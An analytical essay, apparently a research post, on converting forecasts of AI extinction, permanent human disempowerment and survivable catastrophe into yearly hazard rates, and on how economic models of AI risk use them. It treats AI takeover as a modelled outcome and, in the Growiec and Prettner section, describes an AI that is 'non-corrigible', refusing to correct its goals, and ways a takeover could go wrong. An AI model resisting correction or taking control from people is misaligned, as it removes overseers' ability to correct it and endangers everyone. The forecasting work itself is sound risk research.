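The hazards in these tables jump at 2030 and 2050 only because the organisers chose those dates; nobody forecast that AI would suddenly become more dangerous then. More dates would make the steps smaller, but some risks don't suit a yearly rate. Freitas-Groff distinguishes risks that recur every year, such as an asteroid strike, from those that come with a single event, such as the creation of a new kind of AI.

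A forecaster might be sure that superhuman AI will arrive in 2040, and think it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that year and no chance in any other year. At the end of 2026 she would give a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100, which converts to a constant 0.14% a year. That constant rate puts about four-fifths of the risk after 2040, when she thinks the danger will have passed. Using it would make safety work in the 2050s look valuable and work in the 2030s look much less urgent than she thinks it is.

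Disagreement between forecasters has a similar effect. Suppose one person gives catastrophe a 2% chance over the next century and another gives it 80%, and each believes that the hazard is constant. Their average is 41%, which is equivalent to a constant hazard of 0.53% a year. But someone who thinks the two forecasters are equally likely to be right should start with a hazard of 0.81%, the average of their yearly rates. Each year without a catastrophe is evidence for the lower forecast, so after a century without one, the hazard should have dropped to 0.29%. A group's hazard can therefore fall over time even if nobody in the group expects the world to become safer.

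### What a combined answer reveals

AI Impacts' 100-year question had a median answer of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment. That gives

*h*(*E*) + *h*(*D*) = 0.051% a year

where *h*(*E*) is the hazard of extinction and *h*(*D*) that of disempowerment with survivors. Nothing in the answer divides the sum, so extinction could account for none of it or all of it. The mean answer in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* was 14.4%, which raises the sum to 0.16% a year but leaves the division just as open.

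More information from the same person would narrow the range. The table takes someone who gave the median answer and shows what each further belief about the same 100 years would imply, treating extinction and disempowerment as competing risks:

| Further belief | Extinction hazard per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.051% |
| Extinction has at most a 2% chance | 0 to 0.021% |
| Disempowerment with survivors has at most a 4% chance | 0.010% to 0.051% |
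| Both of these | 0.010% to 0.021% |
| Extinction's share is between 10% and 50% | 0.005% to 0.026% |
| Extinction has exactly a 1% chance | 0.010% |

A threshold question can supply the upper limit on extinction risk, because extinction would almost always pass the threshold too. Assuming a share for extinction gives a definite answer, but that answer depends directly on the assumption, since doubling the share doubles the extinction hazard.

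Subtracting one group's extinction forecast from another group's total can be misleading. The tournament experts' 3% by 2100 is about 0.039% a year. Subtracting this from the survey's total of 0.051% leaves 0.012% for disempowerment, so extinction appears to be about three-quarters of the total. With the superforecasters' 0.38% instead, extinction's share is about a tenth. The median at the 2008 Oxford conference was 5% by 2100, or 0.056% a year over 92 years. That exceeds the survey's total, so disempowerment would have a negative yearly risk, which is impossible. Each group's answers may be sensible, but the difference between them reflects the groups' disagreement about AI as well as the gap between the two outcomes.

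The same problem can arise within a single study. The median forecast of extinction by 2100 was 3% among all 29 of the tournament's AI experts who gave one, but 2% among the 21 who also answered a later survey. The extinction share would be 25% or 17%, depending on which median a reader divided by the full group's 12% for catastrophe.

### Where competing risks break down

A competing-risks model ends with the first event. That suits causes of death, since nobody dies twice, but it fits AI catastrophes badly.

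A catastrophe short of extinction can happen more than once, but the tournament's forecasts cover only whether at least one happens. If the yearly risk implied by the experts' forecasts stayed the same after the first, the chance of two or more by 2100 would be roughly 0.4%. That is small enough to ignore for many purposes, but the first catastrophe could change the risk of another.

There are good reasons to doubt this. Some of the 2026 panellists expected a smaller disaster to lead to protective rules, which would lower the later hazard. But a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity might also wreck the institutions that keep AI under control, or start an arms race, either of which would raise the hazard.

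Disempowerment causes a different problem, because it can come years before extinction. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that people will be alive but disempowered in 2050 and a 1% chance that they will be extinct. For 2100 she gives 3% and 6%, because she expects some takeovers to have ended in extinction by then. The probability of disempowerment has fallen, so the formula for the period between two dates would give it a negative hazard. Her forecasts are consistent, but the formula fails because it assumes that one bad outcome cannot lead to another.

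### A model with three states

Statisticians deal with such cases by describing the states that someone can be in and the rate of moving between them. *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* notes that this is also the usual approach when an event can recur until a final one ends the process. The simplest useful version is the illness-death model, in which a healthy person may die directly or become ill first. Replacing health, illness and death with normal life, disempowerment and extinction gives three rates:

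- *a*, from normal to disempowered
- *b*, from normal directly to extinct
- *c*, from disempowered to extinct

The model doesn't allow recovery from disempowerment, which is defined as permanent. Setting *c* to zero turns it back into a competing-risks model.

Llopis-Cardona, Armero and Sanfélix-Gimeno (2021), in *Reflection on modern methods*, fitted a competing-risks model and an illness-death model to records of 34,491 older patients in Valencia who had left hospital after a hip fracture. The competing-risks model covered each patient until a second fracture or death, whichever came first. The illness-death model also included deaths after a second fracture. The rates that the two models shared were almost identical, so including these later deaths added information while barely changing the other estimates.

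If the three rates are constant, the probabilities after *t* years are

*P*(normal) = exp(−(*a* + *b*)*t*)

*P*(disempowered) = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b* − *c*) × [exp(−*ct*) − exp(−(*a* + *b*)*t*)]

*P*(extinct) = 1 − *P*(normal) − *P*(disempowered)

The middle formula adds up a probability for each possible date of the loss of control. Each probability is the chance that life was normal until then, times the chance of losing control at that moment, times the chance that people have survived since. The formula holds unless *c* equals *a* + *b*.

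The speed of the last step matters a great deal. Take a takeover rate *a* of 0.2% a year and a direct extinction rate *b* of 0.02%, over 75 years. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt put the chance that extinction follows a takeover at about 25%, counting any extinction within 300 years. The table compares two ways in which that 25% could be spread over time:

| After 75 years | Extinction comes at once | Extinction spread over 300 years |
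|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Disempowered | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| Extinct | 4.8% | 1.9% |

Spreading it over 300 years means setting *c* to 0.096% a year. Both columns agree with Greenblatt's estimate, but the probability of extinction is two and a half times as high in one as in the other. The two bad outcomes total 15.2% in both columns, because moving from disempowerment to extinction doesn't change the total. AI Impacts' combined question therefore measures *a* + *b* regardless of *c*, but it can't be used to separate *a* from *b*.

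Since Greenblatt expects most of the deaths to come early, the true figure may lie between the columns, with a rate that depends on the time since the takeover. The hip-fracture patients show this pattern. The fitted figures from Llopis-Cardona and colleagues imply that the yearly death rate for a man of average age falls from about 0.36 one year after a second fracture to 0.20 after five years. Putter and colleagues call measuring time in this way resetting the clock, because the model starts counting again whenever someone enters a new state.

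Existing forecasts inform these rates very unevenly:

| Rate | What forecasts reveal about it |
|---|---|
| Normal to disempowered (*a*) | AI Impacts' 100-year question gives *a* + *b*. A few individuals have forecast takeover by itself. |
| Normal to extinct (*b*) | No forecast isolates it. The tournament's extinction figures include extinction after a takeover. |
| Disempowered to extinct (*c*) | Greenblatt's 25% suggests how often it happens within 300 years, but not how quickly. |
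| Survivable catastrophe | The tournament's figures give an upper limit for a first disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, because they include violent takeovers with survivors. |
| Any rate after a catastrophe | None of the forecasts covers it. |

The individual takeover forecasts don't fill the gap in the first row. One AI safety researcher gives a 35% chance of takeover within ten years, which is equivalent to 4.3% a year. That is more than 80 times the median survey respondent's rate for takeover, other disempowerment and extinction combined.

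### The smallest set of questions

A survivable catastrophe can be added to the model as a fourth state, from which people may suffer another catastrophe, lose control or go extinct. The full model then has seven rates, if extinction after a loss of control is equally likely with or without an earlier catastrophe. Three questions to the same person would be enough to find them all:

1. By a given date, which will come first: a survivable catastrophe, a permanent loss of control with survivors, extinction, or none of these?
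2. If a survivable catastrophe comes first, which of the same four will come next within 20 years?
3. If people permanently lose control, what is the chance that they will be extinct within 20 years?

The probabilities in each of the first two questions must add up to 100%, so each supplies three independent numbers. The last supplies one. Here are an invented forecaster's answers at the end of 2026, with 2100 as the date in the opening question:

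| Transition | Answer | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to survivable catastrophe | 6% by 2100 | 0.085% |
| Normal to loss of control | 3% by 2100 | 0.043% |
| Normal to extinction | 1% by 2100 | 0.014% |
| After a catastrophe, to another | 2% in 20 years | 0.10% |
| After a catastrophe, to loss of control | 2% in 20 years | 0.10% |
| After a catastrophe, to extinction | 1% in 20 years | 0.051% |
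| After loss of control, to extinction | 20% in 20 years | 1.1% |

This forecaster believes that a catastrophe would more than double the yearly risk of losing control and more than triple the yearly risk of extinction. None of the published surveys could have detected this belief.

The questions would need firm rules for borderline cases. A takeover war that killed half of humanity would have to count as a loss of control, and a disaster that killed everyone within five years would have to count as extinction rather than as a catastrophe followed by extinction. The forecasts would be hard to score because permanence is hard to verify, but a researcher could still convert them into rates. The Forecasting Research Institute has already developed linked sets of conditional questions about AI, in a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023.

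Seven numbers per person are only enough to estimate one constant rate for each transition. Asking the first question for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the last question for 20 and 100 years, would show how the main risks change over time. This would bring the total to 14 numbers per person, a small addition to a tournament that had 172 questions.

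## How economic models of AI growth and risk use these forecasts

Published economic models use far fewer than 14 numbers. Most use a single probability of catastrophe and assume the catastrophe kills everyone, although the forecasts economists cite for that probability often include outcomes that people would survive.

Five models illustrate the range of questions this work addresses. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in an economics journal in 2024). In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he examined the cost of making AI safer. Growiec and Prettner examined both issues in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026). Gan modelled limits on the pace of AI development in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues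 modelled a race between two countries in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026).

| Model | Probability of catastrophe | Source of the number | What catastrophe means in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, on growth | 1% or 2% a year, or whatever value makes AI just worth using | Invented for illustration | Everyone dies |
| Jones, on spending | 1%, once, within about ten years | His own choice, with AI Impacts' medians as background | Everyone dies |
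| Growiec and Prettner | Many values, including 10% and 1% | Their own choice, compared with public p(doom) figures | No human welfare remains |
| Gan | 75% over 18 months | An example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | Humans irreversibly lose control |
| Roussel and colleagues | 15% if countries race | Their reading of several surveys | One cost that covers both collapse and extinction |

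### Growiec and Prettner's four probabilities

Growiec and Prettner describe the future as a series of forks, each with its own probability:

- *p*₁ is the chance that transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within a chosen period.
- *p*₂ is the chance that, if it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere.
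- *p*₃ is the chance that, if it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- *p*₄ is the chance that an AI system with good goals at first is "non-corrigible", meaning that it will not correct those goals when they turn out to be flawed or circumstances change.

Doom can come immediately, through bad goals, or later, through good goals that go wrong. Its total probability is

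*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, immediate doom has a 12.5% chance and delayed doom about 6%, for a total of 19%.

The other branches have good outcomes. If transformative AI never arrives, the economy continues much as before. If it arrives but people stay in charge, growth speeds up until slow human decisions limit it. If AI takes over with good goals and keeps correcting them, the result is "cornucopia", with growth of perhaps 20% to 30% a year.

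Growiec and Prettner list five ways an AI takeover could go wrong. The AI system's goals may not include human welfare. It may pursue a measure of human welfare that leaves out something vital, such as fresh water, or one that includes something deadly, such as a new addictive drug. Rapid growth may have side effects that build up until they kill people or leave them without any real agency. An AI system on which everyone depends may also stop working.

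These categories don't match the ones in surveys. Growiec and Prettner expect any takeover to be irreversible, so people permanently lose control even in cornucopia. Disempowerment with survivors therefore includes cornucopia, their best outcome, and part of their worst outcome. Someone who expects cornucopia might reasonably answer either 0% or 100% to a question about permanent disempowerment.

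### Fitting the probabilities to public figures

Growiec and Prettner wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet asked experts to estimate *p*₁ to *p*₄. They instead chose values that roughly reproduce well-known p(doom) figures, and warned readers not to attribute these values to the people named. The table shows seven of their nine examples. The last column, calculated from their values, gives the chance of doom once AI has taken over.

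| Figure to match | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | *p*(doom) | Doom given takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, over 95% | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | – | 95% | 100% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 50% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% | 76% |
| Yoshua Bengio, 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 75% |
| Dario Amodei, 10–25% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 65% |
| Elon Musk, 10–20% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 19% |
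| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% | 19% |
| Yann LeCun, under 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 2% |

Many other combinations would fit each total equally well. In the examples for Musk and the superforecasters, a takeover is equally dangerous. Their totals differ by a factor of 40 only because the chance of a takeover is 80% in Musk's example and 2% in the superforecasters'.

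There is partial evidence on the four probabilities. Paul Christiano's 22% for AI takeover is roughly an estimate of *p*₁ × *p*₂. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave a 90% chance that someone would develop powerful AI by 2100. The study defined powerful AI less demandingly than transformative AI, but a *p*₁ of 20% still looks too low for superforecasters. If *p*₁ were 90%, the remaining steps together would have to be 4.5 times less likely to keep the total at 0.38%.

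The totals also describe different outcomes. The superforecasters' 0.38% covers only extinction, while Amodei's figure may include disasters that people would survive. Growiec and Prettner also cite Metaculus for a 5% chance of "human extinction (or almost extinction)" by 2100, with about 3 percentage points from AI. That matches the Metaculus chain ending in the death of at least 95% of people. They cite Toby Ord for a one-in-six chance of extinction, including about 10 points from AI, but Ord was estimating the chance of existential catastrophe of any kind.

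### How much risk a planner would accept

Growiec and Prettner do not use any of these figures directly in their main calculation. They ask what risk of doom a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for cornucopia, and how much the planner would pay to remove that risk. Their definition of doom includes permanent disempowerment, but they set welfare after doom to zero, as if everyone had died.

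How much extinction risk the planner would accept depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. In the paper's preferred version of the model, even unlimited wealth has limited value. With growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. (One passage gives this as 0.0028%, apparently because of a misplaced percentage sign.) The planner would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away.

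The paper compares its 0.28% limit with p(doom) figures, but the limit applies only once AI takes over. The superforecasters' 0.38% looks only slightly above the limit, but the comparable number in the paper's example is *p*₃, which is 10%, or about 36 times the limit.

Growiec and Prettner calculate what the planner would pay by letting the benefits of wealth grow without limit, which makes AI more attractive. Even so, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They say the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption a year even at LeCun's level of concern. That payment also assumes that a takeover happens, which has only a 0.5% chance in LeCun's example.

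### Jones's risk numbers

In the simpler of the two models in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a fixed chance of ending humanity. Jones tried 1% and 2%, and called both values "completely made up". At 1% a year, the best plan is to use AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At 2%, the best plan is never to use it. Both results assume that each doubling of consumption is equally valuable to people, however rich they already are.

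Both rates are far above the tournament experts' extinction forecasts, which peaked at 0.056% a year. The comparison is imperfect because Jones's rates apply only while people are using AI powerful enough to produce 10% growth.

The other model doesn't need a forecast, because Jones solves for the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. AI again brings 10% growth, but adopting it carries a one-time chance that "every human dies". The highest acceptable chance is about 35% if extra wealth keeps most of its value, but 4.9% or 1.9% under two more cautious assumptions. If AI also halved ordinary death rates, the last two limits would rise to 29% and 26.5%, since a person who avoids dying of cancer gains years of life, which extinction would also take away.

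Jones's 2025 paper requires an estimate of the risk, so he begins with the AI Impacts survey's medians of 5% and 10%, which he describes as estimates of existential risk. He then adopts what he calls a relatively conservative 1% chance of extinction over the next decade or so. In slides from August 2025, he compared the survey's 5% with the 0.3% death rate from Covid-19, which Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to fight.

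His estimate of the loss assumes that everyone dies. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. This method cannot estimate the loss from a takeover that leaves people alive.

Jones assumes that spending on safety can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years. He varies the assumptions in 10 million simulations and concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, even if future generations are given no weight.

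### Do any models separate the outcomes?

None of the five models gives extinction and disempowerment separate probabilities. Growiec and Prettner come closest, by giving immediate and delayed doom separate probabilities. Delayed doom reduces welfare less, because people have 50 years of rapid growth between the takeover and their extinction. But both paths end with zero welfare, and in the main example Growiec and Prettner set *p*₃ and *p*₄ to 10% each.

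Gan models only the loss of control. His 75% risk covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. He places three-quarters of that risk in the last three months. He does not say whether people survive, and doesn't need to, because he never converts the catastrophe into money or welfare.

Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% chance of catastrophe for a country that races, and ask how bad the catastrophe must be before pausing is in the country's own interest. Their single value for the harm could be an average over extinction and disempowerment, but a reader would need the share of each to calculate it.

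*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out separate routes to extinction and disempowerment. Anyone who forecasts extinction has to explain why scattered populations could not survive and adapt, while anyone who forecasts disempowerment has to explain why people could not take back the authority they had handed over. An economist could model these routes as branches, but would still need a probability for each.

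### Where the forecasts and the models part ways

The most common mismatch is to treat a forecast that combines extinction with other outcomes as a forecast of extinction alone. Jones does this when he compares the survey's 5% with deaths from Covid-19. Roussel and colleagues describe medians of around 5% as forecasts of "total human extinction". They argue that other catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of control, are much more likely, citing the finding that up to 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance. But the 51.4% and the best-known 5% median both come from AI Impacts' combined question, so comparing them can't show which outcome is more likely.

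The same confusion can affect estimates of cost. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates the cost of several published scenarios of AI disaster, and puts permanent disempowerment at $543.5 trillion, the same as extinction. That figure is the average of the world's total wealth in 2025 and an earlier estimate of the cost of extinction. If people survived a takeover, much of that wealth might remain, although they might no longer own it.

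Another problem is that the surveys and the models use different timescales. Gan tests his results with probabilities of 10% and 5%, taken from surveys of AI researchers. Those surveys either set no date or covered a century, but his model puts the whole risk into 18 months. A 5% chance over 18 months averages 3.4% a year, about 67 times the rate implied by 5% over 100 years. The problem is milder in Jones's comparison, which concerns the next decade or two. If the survey's 5% were spread evenly over a century, only about 0.5% would fall in the next ten years.

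None of the five models treats a forecast that 10% of people will die as a forecast of extinction, but someone could easily do so, since the tournament's organisers called both outcomes existential catastrophes. The experts gave a 12% chance of deaths on that scale by 2100, which is about 1.6% per decade if spread evenly. If all of that risk were extinction, recommended spending under Jones's equation would be about 21% of GDP. With only the experts' extinction forecast, about 0.4% per decade, it falls to 6%.

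Jones points out that his approach treats the death of a tenth of the population like a 10% chance of extinction, because each person faces the same chance of dying. If the disasters short of extinction kill exactly a tenth of humanity, including those deaths raises the recommended spending from 6% to about 9%. Many people would consider extinction worse than its death toll alone suggests, which would justify spending more to prevent it.

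### Replacing the risk with a quarter of it

In Jones's original model, which uses a 1% risk, the first dollar spent on safety brings about $4.20 in benefits. Each further dollar brings less, until more spending stops being worthwhile at 15.8% of GDP. If only a quarter of that 1% is extinction, in line with the tournament experts' medians and Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for AI takeover, the extinction risk is 0.25% and the first dollar brings only about $1.06. The best level of spending then falls to 0.6% of GDP, and below a risk of about 0.24% it is zero.

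Jones's main conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP is worthwhile, therefore fails at his own starting point. It survives if the total risk is higher:

| Total risk within ten years | Best spending if all of it is extinction | Best spending if a quarter is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 0.6% of GDP |
| 2% | 23.2% of GDP | 8.3% of GDP |
| 5% | 33% of GDP | 18% of GDP |

The outcomes that make up the remaining three-quarters of the probability still need a value. If losing control were half as bad as dying, for example, the best level of spending in the top row would be about 11%.

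Growiec and Prettner's result is less sensitive to the risk forecast than Jones's. Replacing their 10% risk of immediate extinction with 2.5% lowers the planner's annual payment from 87.5% of consumption to about 40%. Their planner pays for guaranteed safety, so even a small reduction in risk has some value. In Jones's model, safety work may achieve little, so spending to reduce a small risk may not be worthwhile.

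### When one number is enough

The modellers have a good defence of using a single probability. Jones wrote that *The A.I. Dilemma* was meant to show how the answer to whether to shut down AI changes with the assumptions, not to settle the question. Growiec and Prettner likewise declined to predict p(doom). With one parameter, readers can see what drives the result and substitute their own number. A model with seven rates would be harder to follow, and modellers would have to guess most of the missing values.

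This defence works when the conclusion holds for every plausible extinction share. In the 2023 study of sceptics and concerned researchers, the share ranged from under 1% to about three-quarters. Growiec and Prettner's claim that the world spends too little on AI safety holds across this range if one accepts their assumption that money can buy complete safety. If the total risk were 10% and only 0.8% of that risk were extinction, the planner in their model would still pay about 1.6% of consumption a year, and they put actual spending close to zero. Their claim that the planner would pay nearly 90% does not hold across the range.

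Gan's main result also passes, for a different reason. He finds that regulators can promise both a cap on monthly risk and a delay of at most a year only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as he assumes. The 57% threshold is the same whether the chance of catastrophe is 75% or 5%, because he lowers the cap in proportion to the risk, from about 4.9% a month to about 0.2%.

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) concludes that people alive today should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe, much as a dying patient might accept risky surgery. If the paper's calculation assumes that every catastrophe means death, then including catastrophes that leave survivors strengthens the argument, unless the survivors' lives are worse than death.

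Jones's recommendation to spend 1% of GDP on reducing AI risk holds only if extinction makes up enough of the total risk of catastrophe. If the total risk is 1%, extinction's share must be at least 26%, slightly more than the tournament experts' medians imply. If the total risk is 5%, a share of about 5% is enough.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the decision whether to go ahead with AI can depend on how much of the forecast risk is extinction. In one version of the model, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 4.9%, so someone who entered the survey's 5% as extinction would narrowly reject AI. If extinction were only a quarter of that 5%, and the survivors of the other catastrophes lived about as well as people do without advanced AI, going ahead would be the better choice in the same model.
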